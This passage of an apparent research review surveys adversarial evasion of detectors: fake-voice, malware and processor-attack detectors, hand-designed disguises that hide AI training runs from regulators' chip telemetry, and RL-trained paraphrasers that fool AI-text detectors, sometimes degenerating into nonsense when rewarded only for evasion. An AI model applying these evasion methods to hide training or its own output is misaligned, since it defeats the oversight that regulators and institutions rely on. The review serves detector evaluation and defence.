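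The challenge reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake voices missed equals the share of genuine voices wrongly flagged. The organizers' two reference detectors, both strong performers in earlier challenges, had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry using only the supplied training data reached 8.6%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and large pretrained speech models reached 2.6%.

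The reference detectors may have done badly partly because they had the same designs as two of the stand-ins, and the organizers had trained both on the same kind of data. If attacks on speech detectors transfer better between similar designs, as attacks on image detectors do, voices tuned against the stand-ins should have been especially good at evading the reference detectors. But Wang, Delgado and colleagues list recordings made outside a studio and more advanced synthesizers as other likely causes. Wang (2026) adds that the contributors optimized their attacks to varying degrees. The published error rates combine all the attacks, so they don't show how much the tuning contributed.

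The equal error rate also relies on a threshold that the organizers could set only because they knew which voices were fake. They scored each detector at a second, fixed threshold, chosen on the assumption that 5% of recordings are fake and that missing a fake is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, the detector with the 2.6% error rate accepted every fake voice as real. The threshold was about −0.64, on a scale where negative scores point to a fake, but the detector's scores ran from 0 to 1, so all of them were above it. Converting the scores to the right scale would fix this, but the rules didn't require it. A buyer who saw only the 2.6% error rate would not know that the detector needed this conversion.

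### Programs that still have to work

Changing a random byte of a program is likely to break it, so a generator of malicious software needs to make changes that keep the program working. MalGAN, an early example that Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan introduced in 2017, targets detectors that represent a program as a list of system functions, with a 1 for each function it calls and a 0 for each it doesn't. The generator may only change 0s to 1s, because a program should still work with an extra, useless call but would break without a call it needs.

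The malware detector returns only verdicts, so MalGAN trains a substitute detector on them and uses its gradient to guide changes to the input, as Meng and colleagues later did for text. In Hu and Tan's experiments, detection rates fell to nearly zero. However, the generator altered only the lists of API calls that represent programs, and an attacker would still have to write programs that match the altered lists.

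*EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) aims to detect attacks on the processor itself, such as Spectre. To save time, processors run some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and these attacks use that early work to leak secrets from memory. Full defenses slow the processor considerably. For Spectre alone, one adds 27% to running time and another adds 74%. EVAX instead runs a detector on the chip and switches on the defense only when the detector flags something.

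The detector reads 145 counters of events such as canceled instructions and failed memory lookups, and compares their weighted sum with a threshold. It has to be this simple to decide before the secret leaks. But a simple detector needs good training examples, and there are few real attacks.

The generator supplies more traces. Given random noise and the name of an attack type, it produces a set of values for the 145 counters. A second network learns to tell these from the counter values of real attacks, and the two networks improve in turn, as in any generative adversarial network. The researchers then discard the second network, because it has learned to separate real traces from generated ones, not attacks from harmless programs. They train a new detector on the real and generated traces together. For each experiment, the generator produced about 257,000 attack traces and 70,000 harmless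 ones.

Nobody can run a list of counter values to see whether the attack works, so the researchers check whether the counters rise and fall together as they do in a real attack of the same type. They compute a matrix M of the relationships between every pair of counters, and then the difference

loss = (1/4aN²) × Σ (M_real − M_generated)²,

where N is the number of counters, a is a constant, and the sum runs over all pairs. They begin collecting traces when the difference becomes small. This check establishes a resemblance, but it can't establish that any actual program would produce those values or leak anything. The advantage is that an attacker who obtained the generated traces couldn't easily turn them into working attacks.

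Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues tested the EVAX detector on 1.2 million samples from three published tools that create processor attacks automatically. EVAX had an AUROC of 0.985 without training on any attacks from those tools, while an earlier hardware detector had 0.80. The generated traces may not explain the whole gain, because EVAX also reads more counters than the earlier detector, including 12 new ones that the researchers derived from the generator's internal structure. But the traces seem to explain much of it, since a 16-layer network's accuracy ranged from 57 to 90% with ordinary training and from 95 to 99% with the generated traces.

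They also removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested the detector on it. EVAX caught 98% of a variant of the known attack Meltdown, compared with 38% for the earlier detector. But three of the removed types leaked secrets before EVAX flagged the attacks. Once the researchers added real examples of those three, accuracy on each rose to at least 99%. The generator could produce variations on the attacks it had learned from, but it did not produce everything a different kind of attack would do.

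All of this took place in a simulated processor. The researchers report that switching the defenses on only when needed cut the two slowdowns to 1.3% and 3.5%, which is hard to reconcile with their other claims. They report about four false alarms per million instructions, and the defense stays on for a million instructions after each alarm, so it would be on almost all the time unless the false alarms come in clusters.

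### Disguised AI training

Some proposals for regulating AI would require developers to report or limit large training runs. A regulator would then need to know what a data center's chips are doing, ideally without seeing the code or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier for this purpose. Once a second, it reads nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It classifies each 30-second period as training or other work, such as running a finished model, scientific computing or mining cryptocurrency.

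The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a true positive rate of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. These figures include training runs disguised in ways the classifier had already learned from.

Rahman and Tajdari designed the disguises by hand, without a search program, in five rounds. In each round, they looked for weaknesses in the latest classifier and then retrained it on the results. In the fifth round, the attacker could also inspect the classifier's inner workings. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. The table shows the range of detection rates in each round, first for the previous classifier and then for the retrained one. For the last column, they left each family out of the training data before testing on it.

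| Round | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining without that family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 43–87% |

When the training data included a family, the retrained classifier caught 100% of it in every round. This is weak evidence that it would catch a new disguise, so the last column matters more. The average there was 95.2% across the 18 families that didn't depend on inspecting the classifier and 92.2% across all 20.

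An evader would choose the best disguise rather than an average one. The classifier caught the hardest family 42.6% of the time when it had not trained on that family. That disguise required inside knowledge of the classifier, but a family from the first round required none, and the classifier still caught only 59.1% of it. However, a long training run gives the classifier many chances to detect it. If the 42.6% refers to 30-second stretches, as the overall accuracy does, an hour of the hardest disguise would produce about 51 flags, compared with about 4 for an hour of typical honest work. Some honest jobs probably produce many more than 4, so a regulator would need to know how false alarms are distributed across honest jobs before relying on such a count.

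Training on several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of each of the four multi-chip families when it had not trained on them, probably because the chips have to exchange data in recognizable patterns. This case matters more to regulators, since the largest models need many chips. However, Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight chips in one machine, and they assumed that the evader can't falsify the measurements. An owner who controls the hardware might be able to falsify them unless the chips are specially protected against it.

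Disguising AI training also has physical limits that rewriting an essay doesn't. In training, a model processes a piece of text and then calculates how to adjust its weights. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text. Spreading that energy use over time or mixing it with other work can help disguise it, but the training then takes longer or needs more chips.

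Some disguises created new evidence by increasing power use outside the chip. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises, because those disguises kept the main processor busy. The classifier's nine measurements don't include this extra power, but a meter on the building's supply could detect it.

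## Deciding whether an evasion counts

Before counting an evasion, testers check its validity, meaning whether the item still belongs to the class the detector should catch and still serves its purpose. A rewritten false story doesn't count if the rewrite made it true or turned it into gibberish, and a disguised training run doesn't count if it no longer trains a model.

### What a generator produces when only evasion pays

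The model that switched from neuroimaging to British Army battalions was one of three that Nicks and colleagues trained against GPTZero with different KL penalties. The original model's perplexity on human-written web pages was 8.7.

| KL penalty | GPTZero's AUROC | Model's perplexity on human text | Sample text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.16 | 9.5 | On topic |
| Medium | 0.14 | 10.0 | On topic |
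| Weak | 0.06 | 29.8 | Nonsense |

A ranking by AUROC alone would put the useless model first. (The exact figures are uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives GPTZero an AUROC of 0.57 against what appears to be the strong-penalty model.)

Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, describe an entry to a contest in evading detectors. They rewarded a small Llama model only for evasion. Without a KL penalty, the model repeated tokens over and over. With a small penalty, it got 65 of 66 texts past their detector, but the texts shrank from an average of 551 words to 374, used a narrower vocabulary and repeated more phrases.

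Published evasion tools can produce broken text too. In the detector contest described in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) disguised some of the test texts with DIPPER, a widely used paraphraser. It often produced long runs of white space and punctuation, and sometimes what looked like random tokens. Changing the settings didn't help, so they removed some of the repeated characters automatically and used the texts anyway. DIPPER was the most effective of seven disguises. The winning detector missed 42% of the DIPPER texts, while the other six disguises had no effect on it. Bevendorff and colleagues advise taking DIPPER's success "with a grain of salt", because it greatly reduced the quality of the text. Yet when Nicks and colleagues tried DIPPER, GPT-4 preferred its rewrites to the originals 54% of the time.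 Testers therefore have to check the texts they actually used rather than rely on the tool's reputation.

Commercial humanizers vary just as widely. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, read samples from 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and sorted the tools into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness. The worst tools added invented citations, strings of question marks and fragments such as "CGSizeMake pp 18-23". When GPT-4o compared rewrites with their originals, it rated the rewrite more fluent 26% of the time for the best tier, 15% for the middle and 3% for the worst. Masrour, Emi and Spero work for Pangram, so they have some interest in finding fault with humanizers.

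### Does it still mean the same thing?

The cheapest check of meaning uses embeddings. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The trouble is that a very small edit can reverse a text's meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence produced 0.98.

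Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same problem in software that AI agents use to confirm that a reworded instruction still means the same thing. One such check approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of these rewrites changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity score of 0.96, when the check required only 0.60.

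Frias attributes this to people reversing an instruction by changing a word or two, but restating it faithfully by replacing most of the words. In one of his test sets, the reversed instructions shared about 72% of their wording with the originals, and the full restatements shared about 6%. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best embedding models told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so embeddings do carry some of the meaning. But the best cutoff depended on how much of the wording had changed, which a fixed cutoff can't account for. The test sets were small, and Frias didn't try the checks on output from evasion tools.

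Wang and colleagues, who trained a paraphraser under a constraint on meaning, prefer a measure called BERTScore. It matches each word piece in one text with the most similar piece in the other, taking context into account. They argue that this picks up small changes better than comparing whole texts. However, the scores are hard to compare across studies. David and Gervais's paraphraser averaged 0.81 in their own test and 0.90 in Ranganath and Ramesh's, although both used texts from the same collection. If the minimum average score had been 0.85, the paraphraser would have failed in the first study and passed in the second.

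Two-way entailment is a stricter test. A language model estimates the probability that the rewrite follows from the original, and vice versa. The first direction should catch added or altered claims, and the second should catch missing ones. The score is the lower of the two probabilities, so a rewrite that drops one minor detail can fail. Entailment models can also miss reversals. One model that Frias tested had an AUROC of 0.83 on his first set of rewrites but 0.53, about the same as guessing, on a second set written separately.

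None of these measures specifically checks for a wrong date or a misspelled name. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, wrote a program that compares numbers, dates, names and quotations before and after rewriting. They used it to test 11 commercial humanizers on 20 machine-written documents that contained such details. Depending on the tool, 35 to 65% of the documents had at least one detail changed or dropped. Most of the changes were to passages in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases or terms that nobody had said. With those excluded, the range was 11 to 58%.

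The program also misses some changes in meaning. For example, it accepted a rewrite that changed "rest 2–3 days before the event" to "take it easy the day before", because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. Two AI systems checked the program's accuracy, without human review.

Evasion alone doesn't seem to explain errors of this kind. Tools that evaded detectors better tended to preserve fewer details, but the 95% interval for the correlation (−0.46) ran from −0.65 to 0.08, which includes zero. The tool that evaded detectors least still altered details in 55% of the documents.

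### Is it still readable?

Ranganath and Ramesh applied several automatic checks to the same texts, which shows where the checks disagree. The table compares an ordinary paraphrase, two paraphrasers trained to evade detectors, and a method that swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. The original texts had a perplexity of 27. A language model rated quality and similarity from 1 to 5.

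| Check | Ordinary paraphrase | Ranganath and Ramesh | David and Gervais | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed basic filter | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Perplexity | 25 | 149 | 19 | 146 |
| Rated quality | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Rated similarity | 4.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

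The basic filter only requires a text to have at least ten words and be no more than three times as long as the original, so almost everything passes.

High perplexity shows that a text is unusual but not why. Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphrases and the look-alike letters have nearly the same perplexity for different reasons. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality. David and Gervais's paraphrases were more predictable than the originals, but the language model rated them below ordinary paraphrases. Endless repetition can also have low perplexity.

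Nicks and colleagues measured perplexity on human-written web pages, which can reveal damage to the model but doesn't test the text it generates. In a sample about drug counseling at a university, a model whose perplexity had barely risen gave a rate of 0.47% and wrote that the national average was "about 1,245.9 times higher", which would be 586% of students.

A language model used as a judge can compare whole texts, but it may rate them differently than a person would. It gave the look-alike letters the lowest rating for quality, perhaps because it processes the unfamiliar characters as different symbols, while a teacher looking at the page might notice little wrong. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* also uses a language model, GPT-4o, for its quality ratings.

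Human ratings would help to settle such cases, but neither Ranganath and Ramesh nor Tommasel and Rodriguez collected any. Ratings would be especially useful for Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser, which has an entailment score of only 0.32 even though the paraphrases they print as representative keep the original meaning fairly well. Either the printed examples are better than average or the entailment test is too harsh.

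Human raters also have limits. Nicks and colleagues had two people judge each of 182 pairs of short texts that continued the same opening. The raters chose the original model's text 61% of the time, but they disagreed with each other on 40% of the pairs. GPT-4 had slightly preferred the trained model's text in a similar comparison, but that model was trained against OpenAI's classifier, while the one people rated was trained against Originality.ai. The opposite results may therefore be due to the different models rather than the different judges. Because the raters compared two different continuations, their answers concern quality, not whether a rewrite preserved the original text's meaning.

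### False stories and working programs

For false news, about 7% of the final stories that passed Chen and colleagues' contradiction filter were invalid. If the researchers had left these in, the detector would have been penalized for correct answers. Even a perfect detector would have scored an AUROC of only about 0.97, because it could do no better than chance at ranking the mislabeled 7% below the true stories.

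Such a filter also accepts trivial contradictions. Changing the day of an election from Friday to Saturday makes a report false but may not mislead anyone about anything important. The method also depends on the original report being true.

The natural check for software is to run the altered program and see whether it still does what the original did. This isn't possible with MalGAN or EVAX, which produce no program to run. A test run also covers only the conditions the tester tries. Malware that activates on a certain date, or stays inactive when it detects a test environment, could look broken when it isn't.

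Testers have to apply any validity check to the items that evaded detection. Suppose 80% of a generator's rewrites evade the detector and 80% are valid. The share that are both could be anywhere from 60 to 80%, and it will be close to 60% if nearly all the invalid rewrites evade the detector. A study that reports only the two averages doesn't show where in that range the share falls.

### Choices that change the score

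After discarding the invalid items, testers must choose how to score the rest. The choice between the AUROC and the TPR at a fixed FPR can change which detector looks better. *EASE* (2026) describes a method for making a language model's text harder to detect. Applied to text from a Llama 3 model, it left one detector with an AUROC of 0.74 and another with 0.60. But at an FPR of 1%, the first detector caught 4.5% of the texts and the second caught 5.5%.

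The TPR depends in turn on which human texts are used to set the threshold. Ranganath and Ramesh used the human texts in their own test, which fixes the FPR at 1% for that collection. A school can't do this, because it doesn't know which of its essays people wrote. Wang, Zhu and Chen call a threshold set this way an "oracle" operating point. They set theirs at an FPR of 5% on only 92 human passages, so roughly the five highest-scoring passages determined it, and at 1% a single odd passage would have decided the result.

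Setting the threshold on other texts is more realistic, but the FPR in testing can then be very different. Bevendorff and colleagues tuned Binoculars for accuracy on the sample they gave contestants. In the final test, Binoculars wrongly flagged an average of 26% of the human texts.

Testers also need detectors that the generator didn't train against. Tommasel and Rodriguez's model evaded their own detector almost every time, but their two entries came sixth and seventh in the contest, which used other people's detectors to judge the texts.

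Repeated runs help only if they repeat the step whose reliability is in question. Ranganath and Ramesh got matching results from three runs, but all three used the same trained paraphraser. The runs show that randomness in the rewriting matters little, but not that a second paraphraser trained from scratch would be equally evasive.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the generator. Tommasel and Rodriguez got a 98.5% evasion rate by allowing up to ten tries per text and using their detector to pick the best. With one try, the rate was 59.1%. For a weaker version of the model, ten tries raised the rate from 30% to 80%. Ten independent tries at 30% each would have raised it to 97%, so some of the writing tasks were evidently much harder than others. An evader who can't query the target detector has to use a substitute to choose among the attempts, and may choose badly as a result.

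### An example with 100,000 essays

Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays, of which 10% are machine-written, with a detector that has a false positive rate of 1%. The 90,000 human-written essays will produce 900 false accusations, regardless of what students do to disguise the machine-written ones.

| | TPR of 90% | TPR of 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays caught | 9,000 | 240 |
| Machine-written essays missed | 1,000 | 9,760 |
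| Human essays wrongly flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 79% |

The lower TPR is the average on text from Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser. At that TPR, about four in five flags fall on innocent students, even though the FPR hasn't changed.

The second column assumes that all 10,000 rewrites were good enough to hand in. Suppose instead that half of them lost their meaning and those students submitted the unaltered machine-written versions. The detector would catch 4,500 of the 5,000 unaltered essays and 120 of the 5,000 rewritten ones. That makes 4,620 instead of 240, and only about one flag in six would be wrong.

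## Retraining the detector on what the generator finds

Once testers have valid evasions, the detector's developer can add them to its training data and retrain it. Gu and colleagues tried this with a public classifier, using 1,000 human-written texts and 1,000 machine-written ones that their model had disguised. On most kinds of text, the model's evasion rate then fell to nearly zero. So a detector can learn to catch a generator that doesn't change. It is harder to tell whether it will also catch a generator that adapts to the retraining, or one that uses a different trick.

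### One round of co-training

In co-training, the generator also learns from each new version of the detector. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) built an early example for machine-written text, RADAR (text, 2023). They took 160,000 human-written documents and had a language model continue the opening words of each, which gave every human text a machine-written partner. A round has three steps:

1. A paraphraser rewrites a batch of the machine-written texts, and the detector estimates how likely each rewrite is to be human.
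2. Reinforcement learning updates the paraphraser, with the detector's estimate as the reward. The detector stays frozen.
3. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine-written texts and the new rewrites. The paraphraser stays frozen.

The program then discards the batch and starts again with the updated pair, until the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts. In the third step, training lowers

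loss = −E[log D(h)] − λ E[log(1 − D(m))] − λ E[log(1 − D(r))].

h is a human text, m is a machine-written text, r is a rewrite, and D is the detector's estimate of how likely a text is to be human-written. Each human text comes with two machine-written ones, m and r, so Hu, Chen and Ho set λ to 0.5 to give both classes equal weight. If λ were 1, the detector could lower its loss by favoring the "machine-written" label for ambiguous texts, and it would mislabel more human texts.

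Hu, Chen and Ho tested their detector, RADAR, on text reworded by GPT-3.5, which had played no part in the training. RADAR had an average AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.651 for the best of six older detectors. On text without rewording, RADAR did slightly worse than the best older detector, with 0.856 against 0.904. They see this as a trade-off for robustness. In one version of the detector, raising λ to 0.6 improved both results, but they compared the settings on the same collections they used for testing, so the improvement may not carry over to other text.

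RADAR is also less effective on text from newer language models. In *MAGA-Bench*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.63 on such text, and 0.53 after they made it more human-like.

### Choices within a round

A developer can update the generator in every round or keep it fixed. Keeping it fixed takes less compute, but the detector may learn only the patterns in that generator's output. Updating doesn't guarantee variety either. Song, Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary co-training barely changed their generators, because the generators and the detector were learning from the same kinds of text. They split the language models and subject areas into two groups, and used the detector from one group to score the generators in the other.

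Retraining the detector on the generators' text helped, but not more than simpler methods. A classifier trained on ordinary machine-written text had an average AUROC of 0.829 on four outside collections. Training it on text from the co-trained generators raised the average to 0.850. Training it on text that language models had criticized and revised once, with no detector involved, raised the average to 0.858. Combining these two methods with two kinds of improved instructions gave 0.875.

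The generator needn't be a program at all. In the five rounds of disguised AI training described earlier, people devised the disguises.

Developers also have to choose whether to keep old attacks in the training data. RADAR (text, 2023) keeps the original machine-written texts but discards each batch of rewrites after use. Keeping the rewrites would take more storage and training time, but it would make the detector less likely to lose its ability to detect them.

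The developer also has to decide how much weight to give the new samples. Every evasion belongs to the class the detector should catch, so each round adds examples only to that class. Unless the developer also adds human texts or lowers the weight of the new samples, the detector may get better at catching evasions partly by flagging more text of all kinds, including human text.

### REACT

*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces REACT, a system for developers who have only 32 to 256 labelled texts. REACT's attacker receives only the detector's label for each rewrite, "human" or "machine", as it might with a commercial detector that hides its scores.

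A bare verdict doesn't reveal whether a rewrite nearly succeeded. The attacker therefore trains a stand-in detector that does give probabilities. For each training text, REACT goes through five steps:

1. The stand-in scores a pool of texts, which at first contains only the training texts, and picks out the most human-looking and the most machine-looking.
2. A small language model rewrites the training text, using the human-looking example as a model and the machine-looking one as a warning.
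3. The detector gives its verdict on the rewrite, and the stand-in trains to predict that verdict.
4. The detector trains on the original text and the rewrite.
5. The rewrite joins the pool and may serve as an example later.

The language model's weights never change. The attacker improves because the pool grows and the stand-in gets better at choosing from it. Old rewrites stay available to the attacker, but the detector doesn't train on them again.

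The detector's loss has three terms:

loss = −log P(correct label | x) − α log P(machine | x′) + λC,

where x is the original text and x′ the rewrite. REACT also rewrites the human texts and labels the results as machine-written. If a developer starts with 32 human and 32 machine-written texts, one pass produces 64 rewrites, and the detector sees three machine-written texts for every human one. Duan and colleagues set α to 0.5, which reduces the effective ratio to two to one.

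The term C depends on c, the cosine similarity between the detector's embeddings of x and x′:

C = max(0, 0.9 − c) if x is machine-written, and C = max(0, c − 0.3) if x is human.

Training penalizes similarity between a human text and its machine rewrite, which pushes them apart. A similarity of 0.8, for example, incurs a penalty of 0.5. A machine-written text and its rewrite incur a penalty only when their similarity falls below 0.9. Because the human text and its rewrite have the same subject, the detector can separate them only by how they are written.

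Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four collections, using training sets of four sizes and three random samples of each size. The attacks replaced words, paraphrased the text, translated it into German and back, or had a large language model humanize it. The attack success rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught before the attack but missed afterwards. REACT's rate averaged 10.04%, 3.66 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier detector in each setting. With only 32 training texts, the gap was 6.47 points.

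Attack success rates varied widely around this average, with 0.4% on the DetectRL dataset and 22.9% on RAID. They also depended heavily on the quality of the rewrites used in training. When the language model rewrote texts without examples from the pool, the average success rate rose to 23.5%. On RAID, with 128 or 256 training texts, it was about 62%, compared with 45% and 29% respectively for an ordinary classifier with no adversarial training, so training on poor rewrites was worse there than not training on rewrites at all.

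These attack results use the detector's default threshold, not one chosen to limit false positives. At an FPR of 1%, REACT caught 81% of unaltered machine-written texts on average, more than any other detector in the comparison. On RAID it caught 63%, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 70% without training on RAID's labelled examples. A school would need to know the TPR for attacked texts at this stricter threshold, but Duan and colleagues don't report it.

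REACT also seemed to transfer well. After training on one collection, it classified 87% of texts in an unrelated collection correctly, while most of the other detectors were right about half the time. However, the comparison may contain an error, because its version of RADAR (text, 2023) scored exactly 35.40% at every training size, with no variation between random samples. That would be very unlikely if RADAR had been retrained each time.

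### Does the generator have to adapt?

REACT differs from its rivals in several ways at once, so its lead doesn't show what an adapting generator contributes. Ma and colleagues provide a cleaner test. For RADAR (news, 2026), they trained the same small detector in three ways, each time on 2,500 false stories:

- In one-off training, a fixed generator writes all the stories and the detector trains on them once.
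- In rounds with a fixed generator, the generator writes 500 stories per round for five rounds, and the detector trains after each round.
- In rounds with an adapting generator, the schedule is the same, but the generator changes between rounds.

The adapting generator falsifies the same 500 real articles in every round, for example by reversing an outcome or inventing a cause. The detector compares each story with three articles retrieved from a news archive. When it flags a story as false, the program identifies the five words that most influenced the decision, and a language model turns them into reasons and suggestions for the next attempt. The generator also receives an earlier story that the detector missed, and its weights change slightly. Meanwhile, the detector trains on the 500 new false stories and 500 fresh real ones.

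Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three small language models as generators. They tested the detectors on the falsified stories from Chen and colleagues' loop, then on new ones written by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training. The table shows the AUROC for detectors that retrieve evidence.

| Generator in training | Test stories | One-off | Fixed, in rounds | Adapting, in rounds |
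|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chen and colleagues | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.742 |
| Qwen | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.588 | 0.639 | 0.692 |
| Gemma | Chen and colleagues | 0.713 | 0.683 | 0.751 |
| Gemma | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.659 | 0.632 | 0.694 |
| Phi | Chen and colleagues | 0.641 | 0.699 | 0.756 |
| Phi | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.649 | 0.665 | 0.696 |

The adapting generator produced the best detector in every row and in all six comparisons without evidence. Dividing the training into rounds did not help by itself. With Gemma, the fixed generator produced a worse detector in rounds than in one-off training on both tests, and without evidence this happened in five of the six comparisons. Perhaps the detector partly forgot the earlier batches, which one-off training mixes together.

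The size of the benefit is uncertain because Ma and colleagues ran each version only once, and another of their results suggests that chance could matter a lot. When they removed the written feedback and the successful examples but kept updating the generator's weights, the AUROC with Qwen fell to 0.665, well below the fixed generator's 0.714. The weight updates were tiny, a single step on a single story per round, so they can hardly have caused a drop that large. If chance can produce differences of five points, Qwen's gain of 2.8 points from adaptation means little on its own. The consistent direction across all the comparisons is better evidence, although both tests used the same detectors, so the results aren't fully independent.

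The second test used a new generator, GPT-5.3 Instant, but it also introduced errors into real news stories, so the test doesn't show how the detectors would handle a story that was entirely invented. Both tests also started from the same kind of news reports.

Ma and colleagues also label every rewrite as false without having people check the rewrites. If some don't contradict the original, as happened in Chen and colleagues' loop, they would teach the detector to flag true reports.

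### Old-fashioned prose

In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, their entry to the same contest as Tommasel and Rodriguez, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) looked for attacks that survive retraining. They had four language models write on 66 topics using five methods, producing 1,320 texts. One method, which won the 2025 contest, combines translating text into another language and back with adding deliberate imperfections. They then trained classifiers on these texts and on human texts from the contest, leaving out one genre or writing method each time, so that each classifier scored only texts from a group it had not trained on.

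Their results are fool rates, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how readily a detector mistakes machine-written texts for human ones. With text by Claude Opus 4.7, the 2025 method had a fool rate of 0.99 against a classifier trained only on the contest's data and 0.025 against the retrained classifier. The rate against the retrained classifier was no higher for the other three models. The retrained classifier wrongly flagged at most 4% of human texts from the contest.

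Retraining may have made the detector worse at catching undisguised machine-written text. Galat and Rizoiu report that after retraining, the 2025 method's fool rate for Claude was 0.71 lower than the rate for Claude's undisguised texts. That would put the rate for undisguised texts at about 0.74, so the detector would miss most of them and be of little use. They don't discuss this, and their figures for the original classifier on undisguised text conflict with each other, so the result may be an error.

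They then had Claude write in older styles about 20 topics held out of training. The fool rate was 0.640 for early twentieth-century English and 0.483 for the style of old translations from Russian. The most successful version, in which Claude followed a sample paragraph in the old style, reached 0.798.

To make the detector harder to fool, Galat and Rizoiu trained it on real period prose, adding about 1,000 passages from books published before 1919 to the human examples. They predicted that the fool rate would drop to 0.20 or less, but it rose to 0.846. They also tried the opposite attack, in which Claude imitated human texts from the detector's own training data. The fool rate for that attack was 0.006 before the period prose was added and 0.000 afterwards.

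Galat and Rizoiu conclude that texts evade a retrained detector because they fall outside the range of its training data, and that imitation fails because the detector has learned that range well. Their results only partly support this. Clipped "caveman" English is surely as far from ordinary prose as the style of 1910, yet its fool rate against the retrained detector was 0.000. Imitations of Jorge Luis Borges reached 0.030, while imitations of W. G. Sebald, who wrote in a more old-fashioned style, reached 0.749. Adding period prose put the old style into the training data, yet the fool rate still rose.

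There is a simpler possible explanation for that rise in the labels. All the added passages were human-written, and the detector had no machine-written prose in the same style to compare them with, so it could have learned to treat the style as a sign of a human author. It had both human and machine-written examples of modern prose, which would explain why imitating the training texts failed. Adding machine-written period prose as well would test this, but Galat and Rizoiu didn't try it.

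They used 6,500 texts by Claude on the same 20 topics to test three other detectors, which had been trained only on the contest's data. The pattern in how often the texts fooled the detectors was nearly the reverse.

| Style | Retrained detector with period prose | Three detectors trained on contest data |
|---|---|---|
| Old style with a sample paragraph | 0.846 | 0.19 |
| Imitation of Sebald | 0.798 | 0.09 |
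| Early twentieth-century English | 0.657 | 0.05 |
| Imitation of Borges | 0.095 | 0.37 |
| Stream of consciousness | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| "Caveman" English | 0.000 | 0.93 |

One of the three detectors uses the same base model as the retrained one, but its fool rate for early twentieth-century English was only 0.03. The weakness therefore seems to come from the new training data. Galat and Rizoiu replaced the contest's machine-written texts with their own instead of combining the two sets, so the retrained detector learned from far fewer ways of writing. Their experiment shows the danger of retraining on a narrow set of evasions more clearly than a limit to retraining in general.

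Running both kinds of detector would catch most of these styles, but a storytelling version of stream of consciousness got past both. In a test of 300 texts, its fool rate was 0.65 against the retrained detector and at least 0.97 against the other three. However, the retrained detector confidently flagged all 14 attempts at an essay on music criticism in this style.

The old styles also have a usefulness problem, since a teacher might well wonder why a student would write an essay in the prose of 1910. Language models rated the most successful old-style texts about as human as Claude's plain ones, but no human readers took part.

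### Forgetting and going in circles

Galat and Rizoiu's detector was never trained on the contest's machine-written texts, but a detector can also lose what it learned from old examples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a series of tasks overwrites its earlier knowledge. The usual remedies are to replay old samples during training, to penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or to add new parts to the network for new tasks.

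The simplest approach is to replay old data to the detector, but keeping all of it may be impractical. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021), a paper on network intrusion detection, notes that there may be too much traffic to store and retrain on, and proposes keeping a small set of characteristic samples.

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, also use replay, for detectors of synthetic images. They order 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and update the detector four generators at a time. After each update, they measure the AUROC on the next four generators and on all the earlier ones. A developer needs both measurements because an update can raise one and lower the other. Ma and colleagues tested their false-news detector after every round, but always on the same stories, so their results can't show whether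 it still caught the false stories from earlier rounds.

Forgetting can also make co-training cycle through the same attacks. Suppose a detector learns to catch essays recast as interviews, so the generator switches to letters. If the detector then retrains on letters alone and forgets interviews, the generator can go back to interviews. The detector appears to improve in every round because it learns to catch the latest attack, but after ten rounds it may be no better than after two. Testing each new detector against every earlier generator would expose the problem.

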